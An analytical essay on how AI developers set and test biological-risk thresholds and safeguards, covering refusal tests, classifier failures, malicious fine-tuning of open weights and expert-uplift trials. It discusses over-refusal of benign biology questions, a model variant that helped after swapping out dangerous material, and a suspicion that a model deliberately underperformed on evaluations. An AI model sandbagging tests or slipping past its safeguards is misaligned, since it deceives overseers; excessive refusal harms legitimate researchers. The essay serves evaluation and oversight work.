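Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model had reached the threshold. It called the step "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training, because the model had done better on its tests. The safeguards on use covered only certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

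The step was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Once Anthropic accepted that it couldn't determine this, it had to apply them. It still had considerable freedom in deciding what counted as far enough below, because the policy had not set a numerical margin since October 2024.

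Better evidence might not have changed the decision. Some participants in the laboratory trial at Active Site used Opus 4, and the trial found no clear uplift. But its results appeared in 2026 and were still compatible with a moderate increase, and a result like that cannot show that a model is far below the threshold.

The word "provisional" implied that Anthropic might lift the safeguards if it learned that Opus 4 didn't need them. Instead, its July 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. According to a third-party summary by hugobowne in *CB Threat Models*, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. This suggests that the danger Anthropic was preparing for was close, though it doesn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold too.

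### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and use other software to carry out long tasks. OpenAI had switched off these kinds of tools in its GPT-4 study.

Before the classification, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. It warned that models could help people with little expertise recreate known threats, and that they could also assist highly skilled people. It described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

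A company that announces in advance that it expects its next model to reach a threshold can start building safeguards then, which lets it be cautious about a borderline result. If it waits until a model has reached the threshold, it has to delay the release or launch the model without safeguards. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the tests influenced the classification, because before a company has built the safeguards it has a strong reason to argue that a model doesn't need them, and afterwards it has little.

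### From "shown to help" to "cannot rule out"

Both companies acted without showing that their models had the dangerous ability. A policy that requires proof of danger and one that requires proof of safety lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. If experts put the chance that a model has reached a threshold at 97%, it gets the safeguards under either policy, and at 1% it gets them under neither. At 30%, however, a company that acts only on proof of danger releases the model without the safeguards, while a company that wants danger ruled out adds them.

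The second rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model with fewer safeguards. The same weighing of harms that applies to trials supports this rule when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, but supports it less when the response is as burdensome as a long delay.

Mixed evidence is harder to handle than weak evidence. Suppose a company has five independent tests, and a harmless model has a 20% chance of a worrying result on each. If one worrying result is enough to prevent the company from ruling out danger, the share of harmless models that end up with safeguards is:

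1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose that a dangerous model has a 90% chance of a worrying result on each test. If the company acts only when all five results are worrying, it catches 59% of dangerous models (0.9⁵). It would do better to give more weight to the tests that resemble the dangerous task, but this again depends on expert judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Its rules for biology depend on whether the assessment "indicates" that a model has reached the dangerous level, which leaves open what happens when the experts can't tell.

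Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, safeguards were the default whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Its 2026 policy instead recommends that, for known weapons, every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The developer still bears the burden of proof, but now has to show that the model and its safeguards together are safe enough. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee that it will.

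Anthropic makes a weaker commitment for novel weapons, where the potential harm is greater. It recommends that all developers make the same kind of argument to a higher standard, covering even well-resourced attackers, but doesn't say it expects to meet that recommendation in full. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

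That difference may soon matter. In a report quoted by the American radio station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It therefore aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices. For its newest models, Anthropic wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain". It had lost the same certainty about novices in 2025.

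Once a company can't rule out danger in one model, the same tests will rarely let it do so for a more capable successor. The safeguards then stay in place whatever the successor scores on tests at that threshold. This is reasonable if the safeguards are affordable and work well. But the company then needs a higher threshold for when those safeguards are no longer enough, and it will have the same difficulty deciding whether a model has reached it.

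An example from cybersecurity shows what a company may do at a higher threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI kept a significant number of related research projects on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. This was a much bigger sacrifice than adding a filter, so a company can sometimes give up a lot over a risk it has not confirmed. The case is only indirect evidence about biology because OpenAI had also just had a serious security incident involving one of its own models.

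### Companies as judges of their own models

In all these decisions, the company wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results, and it could later rewrite the threshold. Critics argue that a company with so much control will tend to find its models safe enough to sell. The record is mixed but gives some support to this charge.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its policy during the policy's first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

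In two of these cases, however, the company relaxed the rule it had missed. Its October 2024 revision lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the sixfold margin, so outsiders have to judge its reasons for those changes knowing that it had just missed both requirements.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it released Opus 4. From 14 May 2025, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through someone bypassing the safeguards than through an employee stealing the model. That is a good argument for its threat model, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

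In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons, writing that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a site that monitors changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace a world-leading specialist from the design of the weapon through to its use. According to the site, Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance.

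The new wording appears to set a higher threshold. A model that saves a team of biologists a year of work but can't replace the specialist they need would fit a description based on assistance, but it would not meet the present threshold. There is a case for the change, because almost any good scientific tool assists experts, and a threshold that every such tool reaches would be useless. But Anthropic made the change as its newest models were becoming useful for complex research, when an outside opinion would be most valuable.

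Other evidence suggests that the reports are more than publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stricter biological safeguards in 2025 before anyone had shown that their models needed them. In August 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that its biological-weapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In the same report, Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The disclosure also shows that a company can correctly decide that a model needs safeguards and then fail to apply them everywhere.

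#### The models of competitors

All three companies can also consider what their rivals do. Google DeepMind measures its threshold against a world without generative AI, but it may consider other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

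The reasoning is sound for a single release but risky as a general practice. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The first relaxes its safeguards slightly because the second's are weaker, and the second then relaxes its own in response. Each can correctly claim to add little risk compared with the other, but the total risk grows.

Anthropic puts more conditions on this argument. They apply when it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must then both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It can still use the argument, but these conditions make it harder to do so quietly.

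#### The companies' replies

Companies give several reasons for keeping their policies flexible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attributes its 2025 revision to lessons from its own tests and advice from outside experts. Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially" as understanding improves. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), some observers fear that Anthropic's more flexible policy could let risk rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

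Anthropic also publishes a log of every version of its policy, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on the new threshold for novel weapons, so readers can see what changed and judge the reasons. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He concludes that the whole arrangement depends on trust, because the company can change the policy at any time.

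Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Its current rules require only that it get an outside review when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. Finding that a model had crossed either biological threshold would not by itself require a review, although the trust can ask for one. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

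Google DeepMind may consult outside experts, but its internal governance bodies make the decisions. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the 2026 version an improvement, partly because of the new tracked level, but finds its governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

These companies do set, interpret and revise their own thresholds, so the simplest version of the charge is true. The claim that they use this power to avoid biological safeguards altogether has less support. The strongest evidence for concern involves thresholds they have not yet clearly reached, where the safeguards would be more expensive and the wording is still changing.

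#### What the law requires

Laws now limit this freedom somewhat, mostly by requiring companies to explain what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models for serious risks, including biological ones, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. Neither the California law nor the code prescribes a particular biological test or a maximum score. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to explain how its practices align with both, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise deals with legal definitions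 of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company that breaks its published framework may now face legal consequences in California, but it still sets most of the thresholds itself.

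## What is tested once the threshold has been crossed

A developer that already assumes its model helps novices gains little from comparing it with the internet again, because the result would not change whether the model needs safeguards. The developer must now test whether the safeguards remove that help. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in this position. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry when it released the model in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

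A trial with three arms would test the safeguards directly. Suppose that out of 100 novices, 10 complete a task with the web alone, 30 with the web and a model that has no safeguards, and 12 with the web and the public version of the model. The model adds 20 successes, and the safeguards remove 18 of them. The GPT-4 study used both a restricted and an unrestricted version, but OpenAI gave one to students and the other to experts, so the study couldn't measure the safeguards' effect.

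Developers and outside testers mostly use a quicker substitute, sending the model a fixed set of dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. This measures how often the safeguards work, but not how much a novice could do with the answers that get through or with many harmless-looking answers combined.

### Refusals, classifiers and vetted access

SecureBio calls a model's own trained refusals "model-level" safeguards and the classifiers that run alongside it "system-level" safeguards. A user whose request triggers a classifier may still get some help. When a classifier blocks a biology request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the older Claude Opus 5 responds instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

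Vetted access gives approved users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI has a similar programme. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the institutions OpenAI wants to admit, such as national laboratories, academic groups, companies and non-profit biosecurity organisations. They must have the expertise and internal controls to use the model well, and OpenAI can narrow or withdraw their access. For GPT-6.2 Astra, approval covers only a particular field and use. OpenAI still monitors approved users and restricts the most dangerous help, according to passages of its safety report quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2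 Astra and Sol*.

With vetted access, safety depends partly on whether the developer has approved the right people. No test of the model would reveal a false application or a stolen account. The model's own refusals also matter more for approved users, because the developer may have switched off the classifiers for them.

An invented example shows how much a second layer of protection can add. Suppose that classifiers miss 2 out of every 100 dangerous requests. If the model refuses 95% of the requests that reach it, only 1 in 1,000 gets an answer:

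0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

If the model refuses only 2% of them, about 20 in 1,000 get an answer. Both calculations assume that the two layers fail independently. But an innocent-looking request may get past both the classifier and the model, so the second layer probably adds less protection than calculated.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio found a weakness of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. From 26 October 2026, it tested several variants of the same trained model. One had no biological safeguards, another had its biological classifiers switched off but could still refuse, and others had the full safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. SecureBio counted how often each variant refused requests for help with one hazardous task.

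| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Early variant, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | 100% |
| Three configurations with full safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models refused every request on this task, even with their classifiers off. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio thought this could lower the direct risk, but warned that a user might apply the same help to something dangerous. Some of that help could have been high quality, since the variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task.

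After SecureBio's interim findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant with classifiers off, and this variant refused every request. SecureBio received updated configurations for the launch on 6 November.

A tester who had only the public configuration would have missed the weakness, because the classifiers blocked every request on the task. It would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had turned them off for an approved user. SecureBio found the weakness only because OpenAI had supplied a variant with one layer of protection removed. This is good evidence for giving outside testers that kind of access.

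It also shows that a new model can lose a safeguard without becoming more capable. SecureBio had found no distinct increase in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment only when a new version is significantly more capable, and a developer that does this could miss the loss of a safeguard. Safeguard tests are quick enough to repeat for every release, whatever the capability tests show.

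OpenAI might have found the problem without SecureBio. OpenAI's safety report says that in early tests both GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules, and that the company adjusted their refusals in response. The report doesn't make clear whether this was the same weakness SecureBio found. But SecureBio had a specific test and earlier models' results for comparison, so it could show exactly what had changed.

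#### What three weeks cannot show

SecureBio first got access 22 days before the release and had the updated configurations for only one week before its final report. That was enough time to confirm that the updated variant refused the requests the early variant had answered, but much too little to find out how well the safeguards would withstand people who keep trying for months.

By the second test, OpenAI also knew which task the model had failed. A model can learn to refuse one type of request without learning to refuse similar ones, so a perfect score on a new set of hazardous requests would have been stronger evidence that the fix worked. There is no sign that OpenAI trained the model for this test alone.

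A fixed set of requests also can't represent a persistent attacker. Suppose that each attempt to get a dangerous answer has a 1% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a good chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

SecureBio's virologists also questioned the pre-release variants by hand, which helps because people can change their approach when a model refuses. But a few specialists working for a few days can't try everything the public will try later.

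Three weeks was still more time than SecureBio had in April, when it got one week of access to an earlier model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI kept the biological filters off throughout that week, so SecureBio could measure what the model knew but not how well the filters worked.

Outsiders saw the GPT-6.2 results only after the release. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the model became available. SecureBio controlled its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI alone decided whether the repaired safeguards were good enough.

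### The cost of blocking legitimate biology

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on hazardous requests, so a test of safeguards also needs harmless ones. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts written by specialists. Some cover the most dangerous topics, and others cover research that SecureBio thinks only verified researchers should get help with. A model should refuse both kinds when the user is a member of the public. It should answer the remaining prompts, which cover benign biology, including some borderline questions.

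The table combines figures from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) with results from SecureBio's earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | When tested | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
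| Grok 4.7 | early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before release | 66% | 99% |

After one week, Opus 5.5 answered far more of the benign prompts and refused almost the same number of hazardous ones, so many of its earlier refusals had added no protection that this test could detect. Developers can sometimes reduce refusals of benign prompts without letting through a greater number of hazardous ones. Opus 5.5 still refused more than four in ten benign prompts in November. Most biologists would probably meet fewer refusals than that, because BioTIER includes questions near the boundary between benign and hazardous, but people who study viruses or toxins may ask such questions every day.

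Anthropic accepted this drawback deliberately. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Early tests of Fable 5.2 then showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. The steady refusal score for Opus 5.5, which has similar safeguards, gives that claim some outside support.

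Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1 million biology requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

- dangerous requests blocked: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

The classifier blocks about 101 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. That is worthwhile if letting a dangerous request through is, on average, more than 101 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. It is clearly worthwhile for a request that would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. But most dangerous requests would not lead to an attack even if the model answered them, so the average harm from letting one through is much smaller than the harm from an attack.

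False alarms also harm some users more than others. A student whose question goes to an older model may hardly notice, while a laboratory working on a vaccine could lose weeks. Vetted access is the best remedy for the laboratory, and Steph Guerra of RAND favours it over blanket bans, citing the controlled access that scientists already have to human genome data. It is less useful to a small clinic or an independent researcher without the administration that OpenAI expects of approved institutions. Developers could measure this problem by recording how many legitimate applicants they turn away and how long approval takes.

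OpenAI writes that evaluation must cover both the risk of misuse and the benefit from expert use. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, accordingly has separate sections for beneficial and dangerous abilities. BioTIER measures only part of the benefit, because it checks whether a model engages with harmless questions, not whether its answers advance anyone's research.

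#### Changes after release

BioTIER's repeated tests also show that a developer's launch report can quickly go out of date. SecureBio tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice while preparing the BioTIER paper, and the share of hazardous prompts refused rose from 46% to 74%. In the first test the model declined in its own words, but in the second a classifier blocked almost all of the refused prompts. SecureBio inferred that Google had added or tightened a system-level safeguard. Grok 4.7 became more permissive in about a month, which SecureBio also traced to changes in system-level blocks.

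Developers should be able to correct mistakes after release, so the changes are acceptable in principle. But a company that justifies a release by its safeguards needs to keep testing them for as long as the model is available. Outside testers can do some of this testing without special access, because BioTIER only requires sending prompts to the public version.

### When anyone can remove the safeguards

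Safeguard tests rely on the developer keeping control of the model. They show very little about the risk from an open-weight model, whose safeguards RAND's researchers found easy and cheap to remove. The developer of such a model therefore has to test the most dangerous version that someone else could make.

OpenAI tried this in 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological tasks with web browsing available. They then compared the result with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which outsiders could use only through the company.

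The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. It did only slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 supports a claim about the model's absolute danger, because if o3 was too weak to give novices meaningful help, a weaker model probably was too. This depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution in July 2025, a few weeks before it published gpt-oss, so o3 may not have been far below the High threshold.

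The comparison with other open models supports a claim about marginal risk. If people can already download a model that is almost as useful, withholding gpt-oss would protect the public very little. This is a reasonable argument for a single release, but small increases in risk can add up from one open model to the next.

The two comparisons made a better case together than either did alone, because the first limits the total danger and the second limits the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their own frontier models as able to help novices, so a developer whose model matches today's frontier can now use only the second comparison, the one with other open models.

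Wallace and colleagues' approach is still much better than testing the published version with its refusals intact. Its main weakness is that no team can be sure it has found the worst case, and the developer cannot recall the weights if someone later finds a worse one. The study also tested models rather than people, so it did not measure uplift directly.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra doubts they will ever fully succeed. Her team also recommends several layers of protection outside the model, including checks on who can buy the necessary materials, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response to any attack. These protections do not depend on which model an attacker used.

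### Help for experts and new threats

The next concern after help for novices is help for trained people who want to create something new. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns models that could replace rare expert talent. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that could help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or could carry out the whole process with automated equipment. Neither threshold concerns how easily someone can find known facts, so comparing novices who use a model with novices who use the internet is no longer a suitable test.

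If no novice can design a new threat with either the web or a model, a trial with novices will find no uplift, even though the same model might save a team of specialists a year of work. A trial with specialists should use a control group of equally skilled people with their usual software, colleagues and laboratory, and measure how much time or expertise the model replaces.

Such trials are difficult to run because few experts are suitable. With eight teams in each arm, one test would have 80% power only for an effect of at least 1.24 standard deviations. Marking is also harder because a new idea has no answer key. Researchers can't safely check a dangerous idea by carrying it out, and even writing it down creates an information hazard.

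#### Anthropic's expert exercise

Anthropic has expert teams use a model on difficult research problems, then asks graders to judge the results. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the findings for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so.

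These savings are large, but they are based on people's guesses about what would have happened without the model. Participants who have just used it may misjudge how they would have done without it. Even a small control group would make the estimates more believable.

Graders were much less impressed by Mythos 5.2 when they considered whether the plans would work. No report from any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Specialists are valuable largely for that judgement, so the results support Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace one.

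The conclusion would be less certain if the threshold were based on how much a model speeds up experts. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though it judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic has become less confident about these decisions. It called its June conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it again placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2. Zvi agrees with the November decision but objects that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed it. Without such a score, the evaluation provides useful evidence but does not function as a tripwire.

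MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, raises the problem that the decision depended heavily on exercises with people, while the newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Exercises with experts are probably more informative, but they are slow to repeat for every new model.

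#### OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at High, but wrote that it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses Critical. OpenAI is developing four representative scenarios to work out how such a model might cause harm and which safeguards would be needed.

Several of OpenAI's newer tests measure scientific creativity. In one, which Turner describes, the model has to invent methods for making predictions in biology. Graders score a method's originality separately from its accuracy, because an original method may not work and an accurate one may copy an existing method. OpenAI regards this as a proxy for the ability to find dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The connection is plausible, but a model could be good at inventing prediction methods and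 still have poor ideas about biological threats.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are mixed. Two pandemic experts found it weak at coming up with new threats, and SecureBio found both gains and losses compared with earlier models. According to Zvi, Sequitur Research found large improvements when it tested the model on simulated laboratory work. These findings could all be correct, since a model may get better at carrying out experiments without getting better at thinking of them. That would matter for the Critical threshold, which covers automated work as well as help for experts.

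Zvi suspects that the scores were mixed because GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed on them. This is possible, since OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. But the mixed scores are weak evidence for it, because small differences between versions and between tests would produce a similar pattern. The model also scored slightly higher than its predecessor on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most obvious tests of dangerous knowledge, which is hard to explain if it was hiding its ability.

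The possibility matters more at this threshold than at the one for novices, because OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on weak performance to conclude that their models have not reached this one.
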